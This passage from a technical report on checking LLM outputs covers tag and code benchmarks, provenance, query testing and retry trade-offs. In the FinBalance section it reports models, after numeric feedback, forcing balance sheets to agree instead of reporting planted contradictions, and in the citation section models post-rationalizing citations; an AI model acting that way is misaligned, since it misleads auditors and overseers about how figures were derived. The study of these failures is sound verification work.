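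Company reports use a much longer list of codes. Companies listed in the US label the figures in their financial statements with standard tags, in a format called XBRL, so that software can compare "cash" at one company with "cash" at another. *FinTagging* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used 142 annual reports to test language models separately on finding the numbers in a passage and on choosing a tag for each from a list of 17,688.

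DeepSeek-V3 did best at both. Its F1 score for finding numbers and their types was 0.69, but it chose the right tag only 19% of the time. One cause was the search that cut the list to 200 candidates, which included the right tag for only about a third of the numbers. But even when the researchers made sure the right tag was among the candidates, accuracy rose only to 21%. Every candidate was a real tag, so as long as the model kept to the candidates, a membership check would have passed nearly four wrong tags for every right one.

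The test graded the models against the tags that companies had filed, and companies sometimes make mistakes. Reviewers checked about 1,900 of the passages and tables, chosen to cover every tag in the data, but nobody checked the rest by hand. Some answers marked wrong may therefore have been right, though probably too few to change the overall results.

In *FinAuditing*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead asked models to find wrong tags in real filings. In each of 330 cases, a model received part of a filing, averaging about 34,000 tokens (word fragments), and had to list the faulty tags. DeepSeek-V3 again did best, but it named at least one faulty tag in only 41 cases (12.4%). GPT-4o did so in 30.

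This result may not rule out using those models to audit tags, because the test was narrow. The faulty tags came from the error messages of an industry committee's automatic rules, so the test included only errors that a rule had already caught. One of the three rules behind these cases flags a tag that isn't used in any calculation, which is a gap in the filing's structure and may have nothing to do with what the tag means. Part of the models' task was therefore to rediscover, from a very long document, a rule that ordinary software could have run in moments.

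GPT-4o did far better when the researchers showed it where the problem was. Given two items whose relationship was wrong, it chose the correct type of error from three options 92% of the time. That supports using rules to find suspicious entries and a model to help explain them. But *FinAuditing* offers no evidence about wrong tags that break no rule, the equivalent of the compressor entry.

### Adding facts that separate two codes

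Adding cross-field rules helps only when the database holds an independent fact that tells two codes apart. For example, if the hospital's records include an order for an X-ray of the left knee, a rule can reject the code for pain in the right knee. Without such a fact, no number of rules would catch the error.

Such rules can catch a lot, as the claim-type check in *VERITYGATE* did, but they must be written carefully. Yuan and colleagues describe a coding error in which a patient was given a code for difficulty walking as well as one for the displaced disc that explained it. A rule forbidding the two codes together would catch this error, but it would also raise a false alarm for a patient whose difficulty walking is unrelated to the disc. And no rule about codes alone can detect that a doctor wrote "suspected" before a diagnosis, because the word is in the note.

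National Records of Scotland accepts this trade-off in *Edit and Imputation*. One of its census rules is that nobody under 17 can drive to school or work. The agency admits that there may be genuine cases but treats them all as errors, because the vast majority are. That is reasonable for a census, whose users mostly want totals. A company can't rewrite a supplier's invoice on the same grounds, so a person should review any entry that breaks a rule with known exceptions.

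For the compressor, a company could send every repairs entry above $2,500 for review. Suppose there are ten a month, and two of them should be equipment. The rule catches both, and reviewing the eight correct entries adds little work. It misses any replacement part that costs $2,500 or less.

A check can also compare the model's choice of account with the accounts the company has used for the same supplier. Suppose supplier 2217 has sent 24 invoices, 23 for monthly service and one for filters, and the company booked them all to repairs. The wrong entry for the compressor matches that history, so it passes. If the model had correctly chosen equipment, the check would have flagged the entry as unusual.

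Winkler's approach suggests comparing the amount as well. An invoice for $4,800 stands out when the supplier's invoices are usually $350, whichever account the model chose. The check can't detect that the account is wrong, but it flags the invoice for a person to read. Comparison with past cases is weakest for rare or new codes, which a model is also likely to get wrong. It also carries over uncorrected mistakes from those cases.

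### A second, independent choice

Two coders who work separately will often disagree when one of them is wrong. The second coder, whether a person or another model, has to choose a code without knowing the first coder's choice. Otherwise the second coder is only reviewing that choice, and it is easy to approve a code that looks plausible.

The benefit depends on whether the two coders make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong 10% of the time. In one version, their mistakes are unrelated, and when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong code half the time. In the other, the second coder repeats 60% of the first coder's mistakes and gets the rest of those cases right.

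| Out of 1,000 entries | Unrelated mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Coders disagree | 185 | 80 |
| Coders agree on the right code | 810 | 860 |
| Coders agree on the same wrong code | 5 | 60 |
| Share of agreed codes that are wrong | 0.6% | 6.5% |

When the coders share mistakes, the system lets through twelve times as many errors. It can still look better, because the coders disagree less often and it sends fewer than half as many entries for review. Running the same model twice is the easiest way to get a second opinion, but also the most likely to produce shared mistakes.

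The study of brain operations gives some reason to pair a model with a person, because the surgeons most often made mistakes with the code for monitoring the patient's nerves during the operation, while the models most often made mistakes with the cranioplasty code. *Large language models for extraction of OPS-codes from operative reports* found that professional coders did clearly better than the models and were close to perfect, but the surgeons did no better than GPT-4o, so it matters who the person is.

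Professional coders aren't always that reliable. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* cites reports of human error rates as high as 20%. The surgical study covered one fairly standard operation, which probably made the coders' job easier. At a 20% error rate, a careful second coder would still help, but someone would have to settle many disagreements, and agreement would be weaker evidence that a code was right.

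### Checking the definition against the source

A reader cannot tell what a code such as M25.561 means without looking it up, so one check is to fetch the code's official definition and compare it with the text the model coded.

An ordinary program can do part of this checking without a model. In the knee example, the model wrote the correct description, "pain in left knee", beside M25.561, the code for the right knee. A program can look up the code, find "pain in right knee" and report the conflict. The designer only has to ask the model for both the code and the description. This check catches a slip in writing the code, but if the model had misread the note, both the code and the description would be for the right knee, and the program would find no conflict.

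Comparing the definition with the note requires reading both, and Yuan and colleagues used a model for this. Their software takes the code assigned by the first model and collects its neighbours in the classification, typically tens of codes. A second model then picks the candidate that best fits the note. When the right code was always among the candidates, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked it 88% of the time from the closest neighbours and 90% from slightly more distant ones. These figures are for candidates shown as descriptions without their codes, which worked better than showing both. When the list included every kind of neighbour, accuracy fell to 82%.

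The gains were smaller when the check ran on codes that models had actually produced for the test notes. These are F1 scores:

| Model that chose the codes | Before the check | After the check | If the check had always picked the right code when it was available |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD, an older specialist model | 24.8 | 29.4 | 31.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 41.6 | 47.2 | 54.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a better prompt | 55.6 | 55.5 | 66.4 |
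| Claude 3 Haiku, after extra training | 56.9 | 57.6 | 67.3 |

Yuan and colleagues report an improvement of up to 16 points for Haiku. Extra training on 67 notes accounted for 15.3 of those points, and the check added only 0.7. With 120 test notes, a difference that small could easily be chance.

The check helps weak models more because it can also replace right codes with wrong ones. Suppose it keeps a right code 82% of the time. If 30 of every 100 codes start out right, it replaces about 5 of them and has 70 wrong ones to fix. If 60 start out right, it replaces about 11 and has only 40 to fix, some of which have no right code among their neighbours. A company with a fairly good model would probably do better to have the check flag codes and let a person decide whether to change them.

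Ji, Huang and Wang (2026) reach a similar view in their review of the field, *Artificial intelligence-assisted medical coding and DRG management*. They consider rule-based software suitable for explicit logical errors and treat a model's codes as suggestions for a professional coder. They didn't search the literature systematically or pool any results, so this is informed opinion.

A definition check also needs a good definition and enough detail in the source. The company's policy might define equipment as "parts with an expected life of more than one year". The invoice lists only "replacement compressor", so the second model has to guess how long a compressor lasts. It would do better if the policy listed compressors by name. The cranioplasty error might also be easier to catch if the definition excluded putting back the patient's own bone at the end of the operation.

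### Counting codes over time

Some errors that look normal one at a time show up in the totals. Soroush and colleagues found that 84120, a urine test for porphyrins, was the most common wrong code for medical procedures in nearly all the models they tested. The code is real, so it always passes a membership check. But a hospital that counted how often it billed each code would notice a sudden rise to hundreds of porphyrin tests.

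Better models make errors harder to find by counting how often each code appears. On average, GPT-3.5 repeated each of its wrong ICD-10-CM codes 93.6 times, while GPT-4 repeated each of its wrong codes 3.7 times. When errors are spread over thousands of codes, no single count changes much. Errors in opposite directions also cancel out. If a model records three repairs as equipment and three pieces of equipment as repairs, both counts stay the same.

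Suppose a company normally books 20 invoices a month to equipment. By chance alone, the count will vary by about √20, or 4.5, so a count from 11 to 29 is unremarkable. If a new model books 15 of the 20 to repairs, the count drops to 5, and someone should start reading the month's repairs entries. If it misbooks only 4, the count is 16, which gives nobody a reason to look. At 4 errors a month, the count for a year would be 192, when the company would expect 240, give or take 31. That is low enough to notice, but by then the ledger contains 48 wrong entries.

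## Testing whether an output was derived from the records

The checks described so far compare an output with a stored value, a list of codes or a pattern in past entries. None of them tests how the system arrived at the output, so an answer that is right by luck will pass.

Suppose a manager asks an LLM for March sales in the North. The model writes a database query, and the database holds these rows:

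| Row | Month | Region | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March | North | 7,900 |
| 2 | March | North | 4,500 |
| 3 | April | North | 6,100 |
| 4 | April | South | 2,300 |

The query should add up the North's rows for March. The model leaves out the region, so its query adds up every row for March. It returns 7,900 + 4,500 = 12,400, which is right because only the North sold anything that month. In April the same query, with only the month changed, returns 6,100 + 2,300 = 8,400, but the right answer is 6,100 because the other 2,300 came from outside the North.

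If the finance department had its own March figure for the North, the model's answer would have matched it, and that answer was correct. The mistake is in the query, and comparing March totals could not have exposed it.

### What provenance records

Provenance is the recorded trail from an output back to the records and operations that produced it. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance for database query results. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced whether a result exists. Where-provenance is the place or places from which the query copied a value.

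*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) illustrates why-provenance and where-provenance with an online travel portal that has a table of agencies and a table of tours. A query lists the name and phone number of every agency that offers boat tours. One agency, BayTours, offers two, one to Santa Cruz and one to Monterey. Its row in the agencies table and either tour's row are enough to put it in the result, so the why-provenance consists of two pairs of rows. If someone deleted the Santa Cruz tour, BayTours would stay on the list. The where-provenance of its phone number is a single cell, the phone field in the agency's row. The paper also describes how-provenance, which records how the rows combine, for instance that a query used the same row twice.

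Where-provenance is little help with the sales total, because no cell contains 12,400. It connects data only to exact copies and doesn't follow data through other operations, as Cheney, Ahmed and Acar (2007) point out in *Provenance as Dependency Analysis*. Tracing a total requires a broader kind of provenance called lineage, which lists all the rows that contributed to a result.

But lineage doesn't expose the mistake in March either. The model's query used rows 1 and 2, as the right query would have. The row lists differ only in April, when the model's query uses rows 3 and 4 and the right one uses only row 3. A trail that lists only rows can therefore look perfect when the query is wrong, so it also has to include the operation, with every condition that decided which rows to include.

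A verification layer also shouldn't accept only one derivation, because two queries that always return the same results can have different provenance. In the travel example, a query can copy an agency's name from either the agencies table or the tours table and get the same name. A check that accepted only the first source would wrongly flag the second. For simple queries that select and join rows, the smallest sets of rows that can produce a result stay the same however someone writes the query, so they are a better basis for comparison.

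People often want provenance so they can find the source of a wrong or surprising value. A system can record it while the query runs, which takes extra time and storage, or work it out later from the query and the source data. The second method adds no work when the query runs, but it fails if the source data is gone. Ledgers and price lists change constantly, so recording provenance during the query is safer unless the company keeps snapshots. The design in *Language-integrated provenance* (2016) returns provenance with the query result, but the programmer has to mark in advance which fields should carry it.

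*Proof-of-Retention* (2026), which deals with data that organisations share, describes querying the trail backward from an output to the rows behind it, and forward from a row to everything it contributed to. If a clerk corrects the compressor invoice from $4,080 to $4,800, a forward query can find every report that used the old amount, but only if the trail contains no errors.

All of this assumes that a database ran a query. When a model instead reads rows in its prompt and writes "$350", there is no query to trace. The model can cite the row it used, but that citation also needs to be checked.

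### Right answers from wrong programs

Researchers who train models to query tables ran into the March problem early, because they often had only questions and answers to train on, with no correct queries. Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, call a small program "spurious" when it returns the right answer without representing the question's meaning.

One of their questions is "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?", about this table of an athlete's results:

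| Event | Year | Time | Place | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400m | 2001 | 47.12 | 2nd | Hungary |
| 400m | 2003 | 46.69 | 1st | Finland |
| 400m | 2005 | 46.62 | 11th | Germany |
| relay | 2007 | 182.05 | 1st | Thailand |
| relay | 2008 | 180.32 | 7th | China |

A correct program takes the first-place rows, picks the last one and returns Thailand. A program that picks the first-place row with the longest time also returns Thailand, because the last win happened to be in a relay. Another spurious program subtracts one from the year in the last row and returns the venue for 2007.

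A computer search can find many spurious programs, which reach the right answer by the wrong reasoning. Pasupat and Liang searched for every program, up to a fixed size, that gave the right answer, and found an average of about 25,000 per question. Only about 3,000 per question, on average, belonged to the correct group in the questions for which they knew a correct program. These figures come from an exhaustive search, so they don't show how often an LLM would write a spurious query. A model that understands the question will avoid most of the silly ones, but it could easily leave out a region.

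To fix this, they shuffled or redrew the values in each column, ran all the programs on the altered tables and grouped the programs that gave the same answer on every table. In one altered table, the athlete wins in Germany in 2003 with a time of 180.32 and in China in 2005 with a time of 47.12. The correct program returns China, while the program that looks for the longest time returns Germany.

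For each question, Pasupat and Liang picked the five altered tables that would best separate the groups. They could rule out 98.3% of the spurious programs with perfect answers for those tables, and 92.1% with answers from paid online workers, excluding the questions on which the method failed. The workers' answers ruled out every program in 11.3% of questions and the correct group in another 9%. Some workers made mistakes, and some altered tables made no sense, such as one in which a person died before being born.

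### Testing a query on altered databases

If a correct query exists, nobody has to work out the answers by hand. Two queries have the same meaning if they return the same result on every possible database:

q(D) = g(D) for every possible database D

Here q is the model's query and g is the correct one. A match on today's data establishes this for only one D. No program can decide the general question for all pairs of queries, so Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, approximate it:

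1. They take the correct query and make small changes to it, one at a time, such as turning "at least 34" into "more than 34" or deleting a condition. This gives 94 faulty variants per query on average.
2. They generate 1,000 random databases for each set of tables, seeded with values from the correct query and close to it.
3. They keep the databases that make a faulty variant return a different result from the correct query, which leaves 42 per query on average.
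4. They run the model's query and the correct one on those databases, and count the model's query as right only if all the results agree.

Deleting the region from the sales query is the kind of change made in step 1, so the method would search for a database in which another region had sales in March.

Zhong and colleagues applied the test to 21 systems on 1,034 questions. Checking each query on only the original database wrongly passed 6.5% of queries on average, from 3.6% for easy questions to 11.0% for the hardest. These systems date from 2020 or earlier, and today's models write much better queries. The pattern still matters because a single matching answer proves least on hard questions, where people most need a model. The test was also lenient about constants, so a query for the South instead of the North could have passed.

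Random databases can miss differences between queries. A query for dogs younger than average and one for dogs of average age or younger return different results only if some dog is exactly the average age, which rarely happens by chance. Random data can also break rules that hold in real life. Zhong and colleagues mention a basketball database in which team A scores more points but team B is listed as the winner. A query that finds the winner by comparing scores would then fail the test, although it would always be right on real games.

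The bigger obstacle is that a live system has no correct query to compare with, since it would run that query if it had one. Altered databases are therefore most useful before launch, on a set of common questions for which an analyst has written the queries. The analyst should choose the test data deliberately. Suppose that half of all months have sales only in the North. A test on five unrelated months would miss the faulty query (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, of the time, while a test on one invented month with a single sale in the South would always catch it.

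### Balance sheets that don't follow from their own entries

A query is a single operation that someone can rerun, but in accounting a model may read twenty documents, write an entry for each transaction and then add everything up. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests these steps separately.

Each case is a set of invented business documents, such as invoices, bank statements, contracts and tax certificates, with some irrelevant ones mixed in. People wrote the business scenarios and accounting rules, and ordinary code combined them and calculated the right answers. The model receives the documents, the opening balances and a list of permitted accounts. It has to write the ledger entries, cite the documents behind each one and produce the final balance sheet. Of the 710 cases, 230 contain a planted contradiction, such as an invoice that charges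 no tax because of an expired exemption certificate. In these cases, the model should report the type of contradiction instead of producing a balance sheet.

For each of the 480 ordinary cases, Tumpati and colleagues scored two balance sheets, the model's own and one that code computed by adding the model's entries to the opening balances. A balance sheet counted as correct only if every section was right to the cent.

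| Model | Model's own balance sheet right | Replayed balance sheet right | Gap in points | Entries written, as a share of those expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 40.6 | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 31.3 | 94% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 29.0 | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 26.3 | 53% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 4.0 | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | −0.2 | 91% |

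In at least 40.6% of cases, then, DeepSeek wrote entries that lead to the right balance sheet but reported a different one, so it didn't derive the balance sheet from its own entries. GPT-5 had no such gap. Grok's gap was also small, but it wrote only 40% as many entries as it should have, so a small gap doesn't show that a model did the accounting well.

The obvious response to the gap is for a system builder to compute the total with code that replays the entries, instead of asking the model for it. This gets the higher of the two scores for five of the six models, and for GPT-5 the difference is negligible. But the entries would still be wrong or incomplete in about half the cases or more.

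Replaying the entries also doesn't test whether they came from the right documents. Tumpati and colleagues studied this most closely with Gemini 3 Flash, on a smaller set of 143 cases. Of the entries with the right accounts and amount, 52% cited the wrong documents. Stronger instructions about citing lowered this rate by only 1.4 points. Removing every document that wasn't evidence for an entry lowered it by 26.4 points, but about a quarter of these entries still had wrong citations. So the model had trouble choosing among similar documents, and the irrelevant ones made this worse.

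Citations counted as wrong unless the list of documents matched the expected list exactly. One case has an invoice for £37,480.16 and a notice that gives an exchange rate of 1.3234. The right entry is for 37,480.16 × 1.3234 = $49,601.24 and cites both documents. An entry that cited only the invoice would count as an error, which seems fair here because an auditor can't convert the pounds to dollars without the notice. In other cases the expected list is more debatable. When two finance professionals independently reviewed 25 cases, they found all the citations acceptable, but in 28% of the cases they disagreed about whether the citations were fully or only mostly right.

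These are the errors that Gemini 3 Flash made on the 480 ordinary cases:

| Error | Number of entries |
|---|---|
| Right accounts and amount, wrong documents | 3,890 |
| Missing entry | 1,033 |
| Extra entry | 584 |
| Right accounts and documents, wrong amount | 202 |
| Right documents and amount, wrong account | 85 |

Of the 5,794 errors, 3,890 (about two thirds) are wrong citations and 202 are wrong amounts. A check on amounts alone would miss nearly all of the wrong citations.

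The way the benchmark counts errors makes its figure of 85 wrong accounts too low, so the figure is less reassuring than it looks beside other studies' findings about codes. The benchmark counts an account as wrong only if the documents and the amount are right. If the model booked a compressor to repairs and also cited the wrong document, the software would count one missing entry and one extra entry. Some of the 584 extra entries may therefore be wrong accounts, and the true number could be as high as 669 (85 + 584). The benchmark also fixes the accounting policy for every case, which removes many of the judgement calls a real company has to make.

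### When feedback teaches the model to reconcile

Tumpati and colleagues then tested whether models could repair their balance sheets. Software replayed the model's entries, compared the result with its balance sheet and sent back the differences, for example that the model had reported current assets of $48,500 but its entries implied $51,300. The message contained no correct answers, and the model had one chance to revise.

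On the smaller set, accuracy rose by 30 to 33 points in the three models tested: Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3. But the models also became worse at reporting contradictions. The smaller set has only 23 contradictory cases, so the percentages convert to small numbers:

| Model | Change in contradictions correctly identified | Net change in cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −13 points (could be chance) | −3 |
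| Qwen 3 235B | −17 points | −4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −52 points | −12 |

Tumpati and colleagues think the feedback encourages the model to make the figures agree when it should be questioning the documents. That is plausible, and any repair pass that reports only a numerical difference carries this risk. But their account is incomplete, because they describe what happens when the first answer misses a contradiction, while a score can fall only if a model loses contradictions it would otherwise have reported.

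When the entries are already right, feedback is an inefficient way to get the total. Among 45 cases in which Gemini's entries were right but its own balance sheet was wrong, one round of feedback fixed 84.4%, and choosing the best of three fresh attempts fixed 28.9%. Code that published the balance sheet replayed from the entries would have been right in all 45, because the researchers chose only cases with correct entries. It also would not have presented a model with a contradiction to explain away.

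The benchmark has clean text and invented companies, and each score comes from a single run. The models were mostly small or cheap, and GPT-5 ran with little reasoning. Larger and newer models would probably add more accurately, but they may not cite the right documents more often, because Tumpati and colleagues found that errors in addition and citation responded to different remedies.

### Citations that support an answer but didn't produce it

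Most of Gemini's citations in *FinBalance* pointed to the wrong documents. Even a citation to the right document can misrepresent where the answer came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The citation is correct, but the model may have generated the answer from its training and then looked for a document that agreed. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They define a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and causally influenced it.

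For the capital of Germany, this hardly matters. It does matter for a supplier's monthly fee, which can change.

To look for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues planted evidence. They gave Command R+, a model that its maker Cohere had trained to cite documents, about 1,400 questions with five documents each. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a document, such as "Emperor penguin", added each phrase to the end of a different document and asked again. The phrase on its own supports nothing, so a model that was using the documents properly should have had no reason to cite the new one. They counted the cases in which the model made the same statement again:

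| Document with the planted phrase | Cited for the statement |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A relevant document that the model hadn't cited | 57% |
| A document that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, but their experiment supports a narrower claim, that the model will often cite a relevant document because it contains the right words. It doesn't show what share of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. A relevant document might also give those words enough context to make them reasonable evidence. Wallat and colleagues tested one model from 2024, in a compressed version, and call for tests on others.

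Still, the definition is useful to a designer because it rules out the common arrangement in which a system writes the answer first and then searches for supporting records. Citations found this way can't be faithful. They show only that a record agrees with the answer, which is consistency. A mark from Proof-Carrying Numbers also shows only consistency, because the figure matches the record the model named but the model may have taken it from somewhere else.

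### Changing a record to see whether the output follows

Faithfulness in this sense can be tested without inspecting the model's internals. A tester changes the relevant information in a record and checks whether the answer changes too, as it should unless the model has another source for that information. The changes are made in a copy of the database so that no invented figures enter the real one. The test also needs a few repeat runs on unchanged records, because a model's answer can vary even when the records stay the same.

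Choosing which record to change is the hard part. These are the results for the two March queries:

| Change to the copy | Right query | Query without the region |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 rises from 7,900 to 8,900 | 13,400 | 13,400 |
| Row 2 moves from the North to the South | 7,900 | 12,400 |
| The South gains a March sale of 1,000 | 12,400 | 13,400 |

Most people would try the first change, and the faulty query passes it because the output follows the record as it should. The other two changes show that the query leaves out the region. After one, the output stays the same when it should fall, and after the other, it rises when it should stay the same. A good set of tests therefore includes at least one change for every condition in the question and some changes that should have no effect. The test designer doesn't need a correct query, only to know which way the answer should move.

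An unchanged answer doesn't always prove that the model ignored the record. If the June fee is in both the fee table and a contract, and the test changes only the table, a model that checks both might still give the contract's fee. The tester has to change both, or treat the conflict as a separate test.

This kind of test can show that an output depends on a record, but not that the model applied the right rule to it. For the compressor entry, if we change the amount on the invoice to $5,200, the amount in the entry also changes to $5,200. If we change the item to a delivery van, the model books it to equipment. The amount and the account both depend on the invoice, but the model still applied the wrong rule when it booked the compressor to "repairs".

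Changing the rule can also help. Suppose the prompt includes the company's policy that parts with a life of more than one year are equipment. In a test copy, the policy says that those parts are repairs and that shorter-lived parts are equipment. A model that picks "repairs" under both versions isn't using the policy, so the designer has found the fault. But a model that works from the false premise that compressors last six months will switch to "equipment" under the reversed policy. That model is applying the policy correctly, so its original entry is traceable even though it is wrong.

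Testing four changes with three runs each takes twelve extra model calls per answer. That is too many for every invoice, but reasonable for a sample before launch and again whenever someone changes the model or the prompt.

### Inserting values by reference

A designer can also make values in the output follow the record automatically. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called SymGen, in which the model writes "the June service cost" and then the name of a field, such as `june.fee`. Ordinary code replaces the name with the stored value, producing "the June service cost $350". If the fee changes to $380 and the code runs again, the sentence changes too, with no new call to the model.

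With this method, code can also copy fields into free text, because the model decides where in a sentence each value belongs. The model can write a small calculation, such as the sum of two fields, for the code to work out. The reader can hover over a number to see which field it came from.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues checked the references in summaries of 20 basketball games, whose data contain many identical numbers. Three of them judged whether each reference pointed to the field that the sentence was about. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5, 99.77% of references were right, and with GPT-4, 99.52%. For comparison, a program that searched the data for values matching those in the finished text linked only 35% and 46% of the numbers correctly. Such a search can't distinguish one player's 10 points from another player's 10 rebounds, so a matching value is weak evidence of which field a number belongs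 to.

The researchers judged their own system on only 20 games, but the gap is too wide for either limitation to explain. The gap is a good reason for a designer to have the model name the field as it writes instead of reconstructing the link later. In a separate study with readers, the references cut the average time to check a text by 20%.

SymGen doesn't stop the model from choosing the wrong field. If May and June both cost $350 and the model writes `may.fee` for June, the sentence is right by luck, though a reader can find the mistake by checking the field name. The model can also write a number in plain text without a reference. As with marks in the display, nothing checks the words around a number.

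Another experiment tested the method on facts that contradict what a model has learned. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 for obituaries of famous scientists, some with altered biographies, and checked whether the text contained the facts from the data. Without examples in the prompt, the score was 72% with references and 69% without. With two examples, it was 79% either way. The method protects a value only when the model includes it, and many of the lost points came from facts the obituaries left out.

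### Keeping the query with the answer

When a database produces the answer, the simplest safeguard is to store the query with it. The stored record should also contain the result, the time or version of the data, and ideally the identifiers of the rows used. Anyone who can read queries can then see that the March query has no condition for the region, which they couldn't tell from the figure 12,400 alone.

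Most managers can't read queries, so the software should translate the query's conditions into words, such as "Sales, March, all regions", and print them above the figure. Ordinary code can do this from the query itself. If the model writes the description, it may describe the intended calculation, such as "Sales in the North", rather than the one the query performed.

Keeping the query lets a reviewer see a wrong choice, but the reviewer may still miss it. Similarly, when a ledger entry has a full trail, a reviewer can trace "repairs" back to the invoice, the policy and the model's reasoning, and agree with all of it even if the entry is wrong.

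| Method | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the operation | The total follows from the entries or the query | Whether the entries or the query are right, and whether they came from the right documents |
| Change a record | The output depends on that record in the way the test expects | Conditions that no test changed; a wrong rule applied to the right record |
| Insert values by reference | The value is the one in the named field | A wrong field with the same value today; numbers without a reference; the surrounding words |
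| Keep the query with the answer | Which operation ran, on which data | Whether it was the right operation, until somebody reads it |

### When a matching value is enough

Testing whether an output was derived from the records isn't always worth the trouble. Suppose the company has to pay supplier 2217 for the June service. The model writes $350, and software looks up June's row using an identifier that the model didn't supply and finds $350. The payment is correct according to the records. The company pays the same amount whether the model read May's row, remembered an old message or guessed.

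If the system can find the right record without the model's help and that record holds the value in question, an exact match is generally enough to verify that one output. Testing derivation as well would add work without benefit, and it could reject a correct answer because the model reached it in an unusual way. For this reason, Zhong and colleagues deliberately ignore how the model reached its answer. A query that joins an unnecessary table but always returns the right count passes their test, although it runs more slowly.

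However, the comparison has to run every time, because a match on June's fee gives no assurance about July's. A query that a person has tested on well-chosen data can run every month with much less supervision. Comparing the value is therefore less work than getting the query right for a one-off figure, but more work for a monthly report.

Consistency is also a poor substitute when there is nothing independent to compare with. If the finance department has no figure of its own for sales in the North, a sound query is the only reason to believe 12,400. For a ledger entry, people need more than the final value. An auditor who finds the right $49,601.24 attached to the wrong invoice can't confirm the payment and may reasonably treat it as unsupported.

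## Handling failed checks and auditing the outputs that pass

Suppose the check on the compressor entry fails because the model wrote $8,400 and the invoice record holds $4,800. The system now has five choices:

- Block the whole output.
- Drop the claim that failed and keep the rest.
- Ask the model to try again.
- Replace the output with a fixed template that ordinary code fills in.
- Send the output to a person.

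Blocking suits payments, where a day's delay usually costs less than paying the wrong amount.

Dropping a claim works only if the rest is still accurate without it. A ledger entry that loses one of its lines no longer balances, but in text the error can be harder to notice. Suppose a model writes "We paid Norland on 20 March. The bank returned the payment on 22 March." If the software can't find the bank's record and drops the second sentence, the reader will wrongly conclude that the payment went through.

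The software in *VERITYGATE* checks each claim about a credit card, drops those that fail, and shows the user the rest. After one repair pass, 24.7% of GPT-4o-mini's explanations had no claims left, compared with 1.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Gupta suggests using a template or a stronger model when fewer than a set number of claims remain.

Using a template such as "Invoice amount: $4,800. Status: unpaid." prevents misquotes of the record, but it doesn't provide judgements such as which account to use for the compressor. When the failed output contains a judgement, the system has to try again or refer the output to a person.

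### Trying again with a fresh draft

Suppose 80% of a model's drafts are right, 15% are wrong in a way that the check detects, and 5% are wrong but match the record. The system throws away each failed draft and asks for a new one until something passes. If the drafts are independent of each other, the residual error rate (the share of wrong outputs among those that passed) is:

5 / (80 + 5) = 5.9%

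The share of passing entries that are wrong would be the same without retries. Out of 1,000 invoices, 850 would pass at the first attempt, 50 of them wrong. With retries, all 1,000 eventually pass and 59 are wrong, so the retries add 141 right entries and 9 wrong ones.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula for a limited number of attempts:

share of tasks that end with a right output = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

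Here, a is the share of drafts that are right and pass, s is the share that pass, and N is the maximum number of attempts. With a = 0.80 and s = 0.85, the result is 80.0% for one attempt, 92.0% for two and 93.8% for three. It can never exceed 0.80 / 0.85 = 94.1%, so attempts after the second add little.

The formula applies to one task at a time, and real tasks differ in difficulty. A draft is more likely to fail on a hard invoice, so the retries go mostly to the invoices on which the model is least reliable. This table splits the same 1,000 invoices into easy and hard ones, with the overall rates for first drafts unchanged:

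| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of invoices | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| First draft right | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| First draft wrong and detected | 8% | 43% | 15% |
| First draft wrong but matching | 2% | 17% | 5% |
| Wrong after retrying until a pass | 2.2% | 29.8% | 7.7% |

The residual error rate rises from 5.9% to 7.7% because 18% of the 150 entries that needed a retry are wrong, compared with 5.9% of those that passed the first time.

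Differences in difficulty between problems also make retries less likely to succeed. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, had an average success rate of 27% per attempt on a set of 128 maths problems. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one right answer on 96% of them. Iyengar puts the actual figure at 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

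Whether to retry at all depends on how much harm a wrong entry would do. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this trade-off with models that wrote computer programs until one passed a basic set of tests. A more thorough set then showed whether that program really worked. The researchers assigned a benefit of 1 to each working program and a penalty to each faulty one that had passed. The best number of attempts was often below ten even if computing was free, and it could be zero when the penalty was larger than the benefit. The models they tested are now outdated, but the same trade-off applies to newer ones.

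For the 150 retried invoices, 82% of the entries are right and 18% are wrong, so posting them automatically is worthwhile only if a wrong entry costs less than about 4.6 times (82 / 18) what a right one saves. A wrong entry that an accountant has to track down at the end of the year could easily cost more than that. It would make sense to record how many attempts each entry took and have a person read those that took more than one.

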